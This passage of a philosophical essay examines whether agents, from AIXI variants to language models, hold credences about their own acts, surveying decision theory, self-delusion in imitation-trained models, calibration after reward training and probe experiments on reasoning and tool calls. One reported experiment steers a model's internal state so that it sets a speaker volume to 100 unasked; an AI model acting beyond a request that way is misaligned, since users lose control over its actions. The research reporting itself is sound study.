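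Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward that will follow each act and takes the act with the highest prediction. It has no separate model of its environment or of its behaviour. Its predictions still depend on what it will do later, but no part of it assigns a probability to any act. An agent can therefore take its future behaviour into account without explicitly forecasting it.

### One belief about the agent and its world

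Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, combine them. Their "embedded Bayesian agents" have hypotheses about whole universes, each of which specifies how the agent acts as well as how its surroundings respond. If h is the history so far, w(λ | h) is the agent's credence in universe λ, and λ(a | h) is the probability of act a in that universe, then the agent's credence that it will perform a is the average

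ρ(a | h) = Σ w(λ | h) λ(a | h)

Meulemans and colleagues call this the self-model. When the agent performs a, it updates its credence in each universe by Bayes' rule:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

The agent then makes a similar update on what it observes. It has a credence in each act before and during its calculation, so there are none of the gaps that Hájek objected to. When it acts, its credence in that act rises to 1 by ordinary conditionalization.

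An agent's acts can be evidence about its surroundings if those surroundings contain similar agents. For instance, two programs built from the same base model are likely to behave alike. An embedded agent that sees itself cooperate can infer that the other program will probably cooperate too.

Suppose an agent has three possible acts, C, D and E, and there are two equally likely universes. The agent receives 10 points from another agent in universe 1 and none in universe 2. In either universe, D adds 2 points, E adds 1 and C adds none. The probabilities of C, D and E are 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50 in universe 1, and 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50 in universe 2. In a variant, C and D are half as likely in both universes, and the probability of E rises to 0.75.

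| Act | Probability in universe 1 | Probability in universe 2 | Credence in the act | Universe 1, given the act | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 9 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 3 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 6 |
| C (variant) | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 9 |
| D (variant) | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 3 |
| E (variant) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 6 |

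The agent's credence in C falls from 0.25 to 0.125, but C is still nine times as likely in universe 1 as in universe 2. C is therefore as strong evidence for universe 1 as before, and the ranking remains C, E, D. Spohn's argument holds here even though the agent treats its own acts as evidence.

Meulemans and colleagues remark that an agent does not use its self-model to find the best response, the policy with the highest expected reward. It replaces the forecast of its own acts in the mixture with candidate policies and looks for the one that does best. This is close to the evidential autonomy that Joyce claims for people, who may set aside evidence about what they are likely to do.

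However, 0.45 and 0.05 are also probabilities of the agent's act, one for each universe, and the agent needs their ratio to work out what C indicates. Together with its credences in the universes, they imply the overall probability of 0.25. An agent that reasons this way has an act credence even if it never uses that credence.

Spohn could avoid this by storing only 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, which give the probability of universe 1 for each act and no probability for any act. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that one can always build such an agent, and that it would behave exactly like theirs. They object that it would treat its environment as known, whereas theirs is uncertain which universe it is in. This difference would matter for an agent that explored by Thompson sampling, because such an agent has to draw one of the universes. The agent in the table would behave the same under either design,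 so nobody could tell from its choices that it had act credences.

Meulemans and colleagues also define agents that do use the self-model. The simplest looks one step ahead, as Self-AIXI does, and uses the self-model to predict all its later actions. Others plan several steps ahead before relying on the self-model. As the self-model learns to predict the actions chosen by planning k steps ahead, planning another k steps before relying on it has the effect of planning 2k steps, and so on. But these agents never use the self-model's prediction of their next action when evaluating that action.

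### Conditioning on an act and intervening on it

The table calculates each act's value by conditioning, that is, by asking how likely universe 1 is if the agent does C. The alternative is to treat the act as an intervention from outside, which leaves beliefs about everything the act does not cause as they were. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, express the contrast in terms of a hidden state s, which may influence the act a as well as the observation e:

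conditioning: P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) P(s | a)

intervening: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) P(s)

The formulas differ only in the last term. An evidential agent uses its credence in the state given the act, while a causal agent uses the credence it had in the state before acting. In the three-act example, a causal agent gives universe 1 a probability of 0.5 whatever it does, so C is worth 5, D is worth 7 and E is worth 6. It therefore ranks the acts D, E, C, the reverse of the evidential agent's ranking.

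Everitt and colleagues think each rule fails somewhere. In Newcomb's problem, the evidential agent takes one box and ends up richer than the causal agent. In their other main example, a parasite makes people fond of cats, and the agent must decide whether to stroke a kitten. Stroking it is pleasant and can't cause an infection, but infected people are more likely to do it. The causal agent strokes the kitten. The evidential agent leaves it alone to avoid evidence of its own infection, and gains nothing by this.

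When a problem has several steps, an evidential agent also has to decide whether to condition on its next act or on its whole future policy. Suppose it can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. An agent that conditions only on its next act sees the doctor. One that conditions on its policy notes that it would not stroke a kitten if it met one, concludes that it is probably healthy, and stays at home. The forecast is legitimate because it concerns a later act, but treating it as medical evidence looks like a mistake, since the agent may never meet a kitten.

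The contrast also shows a limit to Joyce's claim that act probabilities cancel out. They do cancel when the agent conditions on its acts. But a causal agent needs P(s), and if its own inclinations are evidence about the state, P(s) depends on how likely it thinks each act is. Suppose that in the three-act example the probabilities of universe 1 given C, D and E stay at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, but the agent learns that it is more inclined to C and now has credences of 0.45 in C, 0.05 in D and 0.50 in E. Its credence in universe 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.66. All three acts rise in value by 1.6, so their ranking doesn't change. In Death in Damascus the corresponding change does alter the ranking, because an inclination towards Aleppo makes Aleppo the worse choice.

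Spohn's premise is therefore safest for evidential agents, which condition on their acts. This is awkward for him, since he wanted to keep probabilities of acts out of decision theory, and these agents calculate with them.

### Acts with little or no probability

An agent can halve its credence in C any number of times without changing what C indicates, but if the credence were zero, the update would divide zero by zero and C's value would be undefined. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent's mixture gives every act a probability above zero after every possible history. Including one hypothesis on which everything happens at random ensures this. Everitt and colleagues impose a similar condition, because an agent that gave an act zero probability could not deliberate about it.

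This is close to Levi's weak thesis, which requires a deliberating agent to regard each option as a serious possibility. For these agents, it follows from the definition of conditional probability and needs no argument about freedom. (A causal agent escapes the condition if it has a separate account of what each act would cause.)

The condition is harder to satisfy than it looks, because the agent can learn how it behaves. Meulemans and colleagues show that if the true universe, agent included, has some weight in the mixture, then the agent's predictions of its acts and observations converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. This applies even to the best-response agent, which never uses its self-model. If its policy always picks E in some recurring situation, its credence in C there should approach zero.

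Suppose experience has reduced the probability of C to 0.0009 in universe 1 and 0.0001 in universe 2. The ratio is still nine to one, so doing C would still favor universe 1 over universe 2 as strongly as before. But suppose the agent also has a credence of 0.001 in a third universe, where a fault has just made its acts random and all three acts are equally likely. When C had a probability of 0.25, doing it would have raised the probability of a fault to only 0.13%, but now it would raise it to 40%. If a fault loses the agent 50 points, C is worth about 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 50 = −14.6, so the agent avoids C largely because it already rarely does C.

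The credence in C matters here because C's probability did not fall by the same factor in the third universe as in the other two. In the three-act example, the ranking stayed fixed because C's probability changed by the same factor in every universe, but there is no reason why experience should change it uniformly.

Engineers can keep every act's probability well above zero by making the agent explore. In the decision problems in *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, an exploratory act replaces the agent's choice a small fraction of the time, so the agent can estimate what would follow from each act by conditioning on that act. The method fails if the agent can tell from its observations whether it is about to explore, because some acts again have zero probability when it knows that it is not exploring.

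In the comments on the post, one commenter calls exploration a hack and would rather rely on an agent's natural uncertainty about what it will do before it has finished thinking. The strong version of Levi's thesis excludes that uncertainty, at least in the form of a probability. Another commenter points out that slot-machine problems depend on exploration, and someone replies that exploring there provides information for later rounds. In a single decision, exploration only makes the calculation well defined.

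### Agents that defy their own predictions

The argument from uselessness assumes that the agent doesn't care what it predicted, but Askell's Bob, who does the opposite of what the prediction machine predicts, does care. If he enjoys defying predictions, including his own, it seems reasonable for him to use his forecast of an act in deciding whether to perform it, because the forecast affects how much he will like the result.

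Askell considers a version of the case in which Bob is both the predictor and the rebel. Bob refrains from an act if he gives it a probability of at least 0.5 and performs it otherwise. No forecast can be accurate, because the true probability is 0 if he predicts 0.5 or more and 1 if he predicts less. The steering program that turned left with probability 0.2 + 0.5q did have an accurate forecast, because its behaviour changed smoothly with q instead of jumping at a threshold as Bob's does.

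Askell traces the conflict to three assumptions: that some process predicts every process accurately, that some process always acts against predictions about it, and that the two can run together. The halting problem in computer science has the same structure, and the usual response to it is to give up the first assumption. For self-prediction, she suggests that one might give up the second instead. If Bob can't help forming an accurate prediction between intending to act and acting, he can never act against it.

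Reflective oracles offer a third solution by letting the prediction be random. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to answer questions about machines that consult the same oracle. The questions have the form "Is the probability that this machine outputs α greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

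Wyeth and colleagues describe a machine that queries an oracle about whether the machine's own probability of outputting α is greater than 1/2. It outputs β if the answer is yes and α if the answer is no. If the probability were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes, and the machine would never output α. If it were less than 1/2, the oracle would always answer no, and the machine would always output α. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 1/2, with the oracle answering yes half the time, as its rules allow.

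The probability need not be 1/2. A machine that outputs α only when the oracle answers "no" to whether the probability of α is above 0.3 has to output α 30% of the time. That probability comes from the threshold in the machine's program, not from the merits of α. These machines don't refute Askell's claim that prediction has limits, because she restricts it to agents that don't choose at random, and the oracle's random answers make the machine's behaviour random too. The machine can determine the probability of its act in advance, but not the act itself.

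Self-AIXI illustrates a general problem for self-predicting agents. It can learn to predict itself only if its own policy is among its hypotheses, but that policy depends on the hypotheses. Adding the policy to them changes the agent's forecasts, which may change the policy, and the new policy may not be among the hypotheses. Catt and colleagues assumed that some set of hypotheses avoids this problem but did not construct one. Wyeth and colleagues constructed one, the class of all policies that a machine with a given reflective oracle can compute. This class contains both a suitable mixture for predicting the agent and the Self-AIXI policy based on that mixture. Kim and Lee point out that such a construction works only if the agent can break ties at random.

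A program can approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely, although it can never determine how close it is. The result therefore proves that consistent self-prediction is possible, but it falls well short of a practical design. It does answer one natural argument for the thesis, that an agent with a credence about its own act could always make that credence wrong by acting against it.

### Joint AIXI

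Without such a construction, predicting one's own acts can interfere with learning about the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied Joint AIXI, which uses a single mixture of computable hypotheses to predict its acts and observations as one sequence. It then plans by conditioning on its acts, like an embedded Bayesian agent. But its planning is too complex for any of its hypotheses to reproduce, so it cannot fully learn its own behaviour.

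Wyeth and Hutter tested Joint AIXI in a very simple environment where each observation copies the act, so an agent that outputs 1 sees 1. They proved that for some sequences of acts, the probability Joint AIXI gives to the correct observation does not converge to 1. Joint AIXI weights each hypothesis by how well it predicted both the acts and the observations, so the acts affect how much weight each account of the environment gets. Ordinary AIXI learns to predict the copies whatever the acts are. It takes the acts as given and assigns no probabilities to them, as Spohn recommended.

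Rescaling Joint AIXI's probabilities repairs part of the failure. They can add up to less than 1 because some of the agent's hypotheses are programs that may stop producing output. If the agent rescales them to add up to 1 at every step, it learns any deterministic environment, however it acts. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to stochastic environments, but the question is open. The sequences of acts that cause trouble also can't be generated by any computer, and an adversary would have to choose them. Joint AIXI chooses its own acts, and nobody has shown whether it would ever choose such a sequence.

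## A language model's next-token probabilities as predictions and as choices

Like joint AIXI, a language model learns its own acts and the world's responses as one sequence. A chat log is a single string of tokens, and one network assigns probabilities to both the user's words and its own. These probabilities are about different things at different stages of the model's development.

Suppose a robot's operators keep written logs, and one log breaks off after "At the junction, turn". A base model gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3.

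### From forecast to choice

Training penalises a base model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If operators wrote "left" in 70% of such logs, the average penalty is 0.61 for a probability of 0.7 and 0.76 for a probability of 0.9, so training pushes the probability towards 0.7. The probability has a belief's direction of fit, because a mismatch with the logs is an error in the probability. If the probability is a credence, it is a credence that the person who wrote this log wrote "left" next.

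An engineer now connects the model to the robot. A program samples a word from the model's probabilities and adds it to the log, and the robot carries out the command. The network hasn't changed, but the 0.7 now determines how often the robot turns left. It is still a forecast of what an operator would have written. It also matches the robot's behaviour, but only because the program samples from it. If the network had computed 0.2, the robot would have turned left 20% of the time, and the 0.2 would have matched its behaviour just as accurately.

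Changing the temperature shows how these readings differ. As with any softmax policy, a temperature of 0.5 turns 0.7 into 0.84, and a temperature of 2 turns it into 0.60. Both adjusted figures are worse forecasts of the operators' words than the original, with average penalties of 0.68 and 0.63, but they are correct by definition as action probabilities. If we read the network's own 0.7 as its credence about what the robot will do, it is wrong at every temperature except 1. The network usually has no information about the temperature, because it is applied after the network has finished computing.

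Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, discuss temperature as a problem for any attempt to infer a model's credences from its answers, since a user can change the answers by adjusting the temperature, without changing the model. They suggest that a temperature of 1 is the least arbitrary choice because developers typically use it in training. This is a good reason to treat a token's probability at temperature 1 as the model's forecast of text, but not as a forecast of the model's own behaviour, which depends on the temperature the user has set.

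Developers then train the model on reward, with updates that resemble REINFORCE. They usually add a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from the base model. With this penalty, the best policy multiplies each option's base probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results. If the right-hand corridor earns 1 more unit of reward than the left and β is 0.5, the odds on "right" rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which gives "right" a probability of 0.76 and "left" 0.24.

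The 0.24 probability of "left" depends on both the operators' habits and the size of the reward. It is a poor forecast of what operators write, and it is not a credence that left is the better corridor, since right is better every time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "right" to 0.91, which makes the robot more decisive. The change no longer spoils a good forecast, because the 0.24 was already a poor one.

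Measurements on real models show a similar change. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) grouped sampled answers by meaning and compared how often a model gave an answer with how often that answer was right. The two figures matched for nearly all the base models when they answered immediately, even for models with under a billion parameters. Later training could break the match. This can happen when a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If its evidence makes A 70% likely and B 30% likely, it earns most by always answering A. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) also reports that training on right-or-wrong rewards makes calibration worse.

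A base model's answer probabilities can work quite well as credences about the world, at least for questions it answers without reasoning first. Training with reward then turns these probabilities into choices among answers. Evidence about the model's own habits doesn't correct them at either stage.

### Mistaking one's own act for an expert's

Once a model's words enter the text, the network processes them like any other words. *Shaking the foundations* calls the resulting error self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where it is always opens the right one. A model trained on records of the expert's choices that omit what the expert knew learns to give each box a probability of 1/2, and it also learns that a prize always follows the choice.

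The model now has to open a box itself. It samples, and the result is box 1. If it conditions on this act as it would on the expert's, it calculates

P(prize in 1 | opens 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

and expects the prize with certainty. If it had sampled box 2, it would have been equally certain that the prize was there. If it treats the act as an intervention, the act tells it nothing about the boxes:

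P(prize in 1 | do(opens 1)) = 1/2

This is correct, because the model will find the frog half the time.

The model's mistake was to use the expert's probabilities of opening box 1, which are 1 when the prize is there and 0 when it isn't, instead of its own, which are 1/2 in both cases. With its own probabilities, ordinary conditioning gives (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2, the same as intervening. The delusion comes from using a model of someone else as a self-model, and a correct self-model would remove it. Spohn would have warned against assigning a probability to one's own act, but that didn't cause the error, since the 1/2 the model assigned to opening box 1 was accurate.

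The error can persist despite contrary evidence. *Shaking the foundations* also describes five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.2 that any given machine is the best, then plays machine 3 and loses. If it conditions on its own choice, the probability that machine 3 is the best rises to 0.6 and the loss lowers it only to 0.33, so the model is more confident in the machine than it was before playing. If it treats its choice as an intervention, the probability falls to 0.08.

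The paper shows three runs of 20 plays with each method. In one run with conditioning, the model played the same wrong machine 19 times and won five times. In another, it mostly played a different wrong machine, and in the third it found the best one. With intervening, the model chose the best machine in at least four of the last five plays of every run.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) call the same error auto-suggestive delusion in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. In their example, a language model without the information to identify a research paper's author outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. The text now names Maxwell as the author, and people who write such sentences generally know who the author is. The model therefore continues as if it knew, and may generate further text defending the guess.

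Experiments on self-correction find something similar. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether models correct a mistake in their own output as readily as the identical mistake in a user's message. Most corrected their own mistakes much less often. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives the average blind-spot rate for fourteen open models as 64.5%, and notes that adding the word "Wait" reduces it by 89.3%. Self-delusion would help to explain this gap, but *Self-Correction Bench* offers the simpler explanation that training texts rarely show writers correcting themselves. The effect of adding "Wait" also suggests that the models could already detect the mistakes.

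### Training on the model's own outputs

As a remedy, *Shaking the foundations* proposes having an expert watch the model act and state at each step what the expert would have done. The expert needs to know the hidden facts, so recorded demonstrations are not enough. Douglas and colleagues show that a model can also recover by training on the results of its own actions. In the box game, the new records would include frogs, and the model would learn that opening a box leads to a prize only half the time.

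They tested this with a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The last five settings of the code change from game to game, and only the experts know them. A small model trained on the experts' games learned to expect the lock to open once it had flipped the last switches. After it trained on its own attempts, it stopped predicting as if it knew the code, and a measure of this delusion fell from 1.3863 to 0.1773. Its success rate hardly moved, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it had no way to learn the code.

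Douglas and colleagues describe a second error, predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model is wrong about its own later moves. For example, suppose a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. A model learns from players who choose at random. To make it play well, its users ask it what a player who won probably did first.

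Random players who start with a diamond win a quarter of the time, since they need two more diamonds. Those who start with a heart win half the time. The probability that a winner started with a diamond is therefore

(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

so the model usually starts with a heart. Yet if it did start with a diamond, it would win every time, because every winner who started that way played two more. In effect, it avoids the diamond because it expects a random player to take over. The no-act-credence thesis allows predictions of later acts, and this one is simply about the wrong player.

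Suppose the model now trains on the games it has won, and users ask the same question again. Half of the games it won start with a diamond, and this share rises to 67%, 80% and 89% over the next three rounds of training. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this procedure leads to an optimal policy in any game of this general kind, provided that the first policy gives every move a nonzero probability.

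The figures from 1/2 onwards match those Harper obtained from the Darwin dynamic, because both calculations assume success and infer the act. But retraining has to correct both the model's forecast and its choices. A single round corrects the forecast, because the model has now learned that it always wins after a diamond. The remaining rounds don't change that forecast and only make the model more likely to act on it. After the first round, diamonds win twice as often as hearts in the model's data, but it still starts with a heart half the time.

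In noughts and crosses, a model that trained on its own games and moved first against a random opponent raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.82 and then to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. But the measured gap between its predictions and its play did not fall steadily, though the theorem guarantees this only in the limit. These were small models playing simple games, and Douglas and colleagues leave full-scale language models to later work.

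Training a model on its own outputs also changes what its next-token probabilities are about. If logs written by the model replace the operators' logs, the 0.7 for "left" becomes a forecast of the model's own words, and the log penalty corrects it against what the model did, so it seems like an act credence. But at temperature 1, without any selection by reward, the evidence can't favour one value over another, because the model produces data that match whatever value it starts with. A model that gives "left" 0.7 writes "left" 70% of the time and learns 0.7 again, and one that gives it 0.2 learns 0.2.

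At a temperature of 0.5, the evidence does change the model's probability for "left", but that probability stays below the rate at which the model writes "left" until the model is wholly predictable. The model starts with a probability of 0.7 and writes "left" 84% of the time. After it learns 0.84, it writes "left" 97% of the time, and after one more round it does so 99.9% of the time.

### An answer's probability during written reasoning

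The junction model draws one word without weighing any options. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can compare options and change the answer, so they are better candidates for deliberation. Halfway through its reasoning about a multiple-choice question, such a model may already lean towards answer C.

Researchers measure this leaning in two main ways. They cut the reasoning short, force an answer and record the probability of each option. Or they train a probe, a small separate program that predicts the model's eventual answer from the network's internal activity.

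When a language model is forced to answer before it finishes reasoning, its answer probabilities correspond to the "default mixed act" in Pacuit's account of Skyrms's model, the lottery an undecided agent falls back on if interrupted. These probabilities can differ from a forecast of the language model's final answer. For example, a language model stopped halfway through adding a column of figures may answer "340" with probability 0.9. The probability that its final answer will be 340 may be close to zero, because it still has figures to add.

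Some studies find that the answer usually doesn't change. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced Qwen3 models to answer after every sentence of reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter model changed its answer in only 32% of queries, and it wrote 760 more tokens on average after its last change. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), an event-forecasting model's forced answer matched its usual answer on 67% of questions, and reasoning mostly concentrated probability on a candidate already in the lead.

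Other tasks give the opposite result. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped Qwen 2.5 models during arithmetic word problems. After the first step, a model could correctly answer fewer than 5% of the problems it eventually got right. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used tasks such as working out whether a count is odd or even. A probe did no better than chance until the last item, when its accuracy passed 90%.

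In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared easy and hard questions. They trained probes on two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, and had another language model look for a settled answer in the written reasoning alone. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe could predict the answer almost from the start, while the text still seemed undecided. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the model reading the text both began near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, their rates of improvement differed by 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions.

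The easy questions don't test the no-act-credence thesis, because reasoning that cannot change the answer is not deliberation about it. The hard questions are more useful because the model has partial leanings while its reasoning can still affect the answer, which is the situation Levi and Joyce disagreed about. But the 0.6 for C is the probe's forecast. Researchers trained the probe on many examples of the model's behaviour, so it forecasts the answer from a spectator's position, and Levi allowed spectators to predict an agent's acts.

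A probe that seems to reveal a model's decision may also be detecting only the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave models puzzles with several named candidates and applied probes just before the model wrote the name of a wrong one. In Qwen3.5-4B, one probe correctly identified the upcoming name 97% of the time. Another, trained to identify the final answer, was right 22% of the time, against a chance level of 19%.

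This doesn't explain every result. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions with a different kind of probe, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention, and was readable even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time.

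In that setting, the probe tracks what the model will answer rather than what is true. It may be tracking the model's credence that C is correct, or the model's disposition to write "C". The two normally go together in a model that tries to answer correctly, but an experimenter could separate them by instructing the model to give a wrong answer and checking which one the probe follows.

Deciding whether to use a tool, such as a search engine, is more clearly a choice of act. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would call a tool. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored above 0.9 before the model had written any reasoning, for both models and both sets of tasks tested. Their scores dropped early in the reasoning and then recovered. The probes' first prediction matched their last in more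 than 80% of cases.

They then changed the internal state that the probe was reading by adding the average difference between cases with and without a tool call. At the strongest setting, pushing towards a call changed the model's choice in 21% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the tasks, and pushing away from one changed it in 11% to 58%. A push in an unrelated direction changed nothing. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. After the push, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

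Overwriting the 0.66 in the robot's separate self-model did not change its turns, because that number was only a forecast. In contrast, changing the state that predicts a language model's tool call often changes the call, so this state works more like a partial intention. However, Esakkiraja and colleagues kept changing the state throughout the reasoning, so their experiment can't show that the state before the reasoning determines the choice. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) found that the signal for an unnecessary call mostly forms later. In Qwen3-4B, a detector's average precision for such calls was 0.083 at the end of the prompt and 0.676 at the end of the reasoning.

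The forced answer and the tool-call state are therefore best described as half-formed intentions, and the probe's output as an observer's forecast. To have an act credence as well, the model would have to use the likelihood of its own act as a premise, which none of these experiments tests for. For example, it might look up a date early because it expects to run a search that needs one.

### The dispute over credences in language models

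Some philosophers doubt that language models have credences about anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that models learn only to predict tokens, so any beliefs they have are about statistical correlations between tokens. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that base models generally lack beliefs, because a false belief is defective, while a base model's internal representation of the world can be false and still work perfectly if it helps predict the text. The paper argues that training models to answer truthfully changes this, because false internal states then become defective.

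Even if that is right about base models, the argument doesn't seem to apply to beliefs about the text itself. To predict the next word in a log correctly is also to be right about whether "the next word in this log is 'left'" is true. The sceptics can therefore accept that a model has a credence in this proposition, which is what the junction model's 0.7 expressed before anyone connected the model to the wheels.

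*Are language models rational?* also proposes a way to calculate credences. One asks the model whether p is the case, adds up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing and all the ways of disagreeing, and divides:

credence in p = agree / (agree + disagree)

If "yes" and its equivalents have a probability of 0.6, "no" and its equivalents 0.2, and all other replies 0.2, the credence in p is 0.75.

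Keeling and Street reject a very similar formula. Replies such as "probably" and "unsure" also express an attitude to p, and there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of "probably" with a 70% chance of "yes". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities. *Are language models rational?* answers the first objection by leaving out replies that comment on the model's own certainty, so that one can check separately whether those comments fit its credences.

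Reward training raises another difficulty for the formula, which is meant for models trained to be truthful. A simple reward for correct answers pushes the probability of "yes" towards 1 whenever p is more likely than not, so the formula would assign a credence of nearly 1 to a model whose evidence supports 0.7. A reward based on a proper scoring rule would avoid this if the model reported a number, but the formula uses the probability of a word. *Position: Express Your Doubts* argues more generally that different stages of training and different uses call for conflicting output probabilities, and concludes that nobody should read them as probabilities about the world.

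Researchers may also infer a model's credence from how often it gives an answer. If it names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 attempts, they may infer a credence of about 0.95. Keeling and Street think this could work at temperature 1, but they see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should match the strength of a belief. Icard's account would provide a reason, since it identifies many subjective probabilities with propensities to generate possibilities.

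However, applying the method to the model's own acts would imply that every model knows its own tendencies perfectly, and that a roulette wheel does too.

Internal states are more promising, because researchers can examine them separately from the act. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for counting such a state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The tool-call state is fairly accurate, and experiments that altered it suggest that the model uses it. Esakkiraja and colleagues did not test whether it is coherent with the model's other states.

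These criteria are also too permissive for acts. Keeling and Street warn that a probe could predict whether statements are true by detecting desires instead of beliefs, if the desires correlated with the truth. Such a correlation would be an odd coincidence for most facts about the world, but it is normal for acts, because agents tend to do what they want. A model's desire to call a tool would accurately predict the call, and the model would certainly use that desire. To count as a credence, the state should also change when the model learns something that affects whether it will call the tool but not whether it wants to, such as that the connection often fails.

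*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses a looser standard. It asks only whether a model's various outputs are predictable from a single underlying state of belief, and finds it useful to attribute such states to models. It acknowledges that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that models believe anything. By this standard, one could attribute an act credence to the junction model if that helped to predict its other behaviour, such as whether it called the lift.

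Stated confidence is the remaining candidate for a credence, and in some ways the weakest. When a model writes "75%", that figure is itself sampled, and another sample might have been "90%". *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* found that responses giving the same answer stated different levels of confidence. Reward can also shape these statements, as it can any other output. But the statement "I will probably turn left" is a separate output from the turn, so it can be wrong, unlike the 0.7 probability from which the turn is sampled.

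## Experiments on whether language models can predict their own behaviour

If a language model writes that it will probably turn left, an experimenter can compare that prediction with how often it does. Since 2024, several research groups have made such comparisons, mostly with simpler choices.

### Answers to hypothetical prompts

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict properties of their own responses. For example, a model had to predict the second character of the response it would give to the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount". In a separate conversation, the researchers gave it only the unfinished sentence, at temperature 0. If it wrote "Fuji", the correct prediction was "u". The researchers asked for a property of the response because a model could produce the response itself by completing the sentence. Models also had to predict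 whether a number they gave would be odd or even, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They had to make these predictions without written reasoning.

At first the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

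Their main comparison was with an outsider. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, after training on just as many examples of Llama's behaviour, predicted them 31.8% of the time. In the other direction, GPT-4o's 49.4% on itself compares with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o. Since each model won on its own behaviour, the result can't simply mean that one is the better predictor. More data didn't close the gap either, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%. (Binder and colleagues also checked that training had not simply made the answers more predictable. On prompts chosen so that answers varied as much after training as before, the result held.)

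The researchers suspect that the models simulate themselves, internally working out an answer such as "Fuji" and then identifying its second letter, all in one pass. That would explain why the same training failed for longer outputs. The models did no better than the guessing baseline when asked to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or the sentiment of a film review they would write.

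If self-simulation is the right explanation, the model predicts what it would do by making the choice hypothetically, without using evidence about its habits. A diner asked what she would order at a certain restaurant may do the same, by picturing the menu and choosing. This explanation is close to the transparency claim, so the result gives little reason to reject the no-act-credence thesis.

Binder and colleagues also compared forecasts with behaviour at temperature 1, sampling each 20 times. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. When asked to forecast the second letter of its answer, it should say "a" 70% of the time. For Llama, training on its own behaviour cut the average error on animal prompts from 23.0 to 8.7, although the training examples contained only its most likely answers, not how often it gave others.

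The match is between two sampling frequencies, which doesn't show that the model has accurate credences about its own answers. As with Icard's die, someone with a credence of 0.7 in "a" should predict "a" every time. A model that privately sampled an animal and reported its second letter would predict "a" only 70% of the time, and would be right 58% of the time. No part of it would need a credence of 0.7 about what it will say.

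### Similarity as a rival explanation

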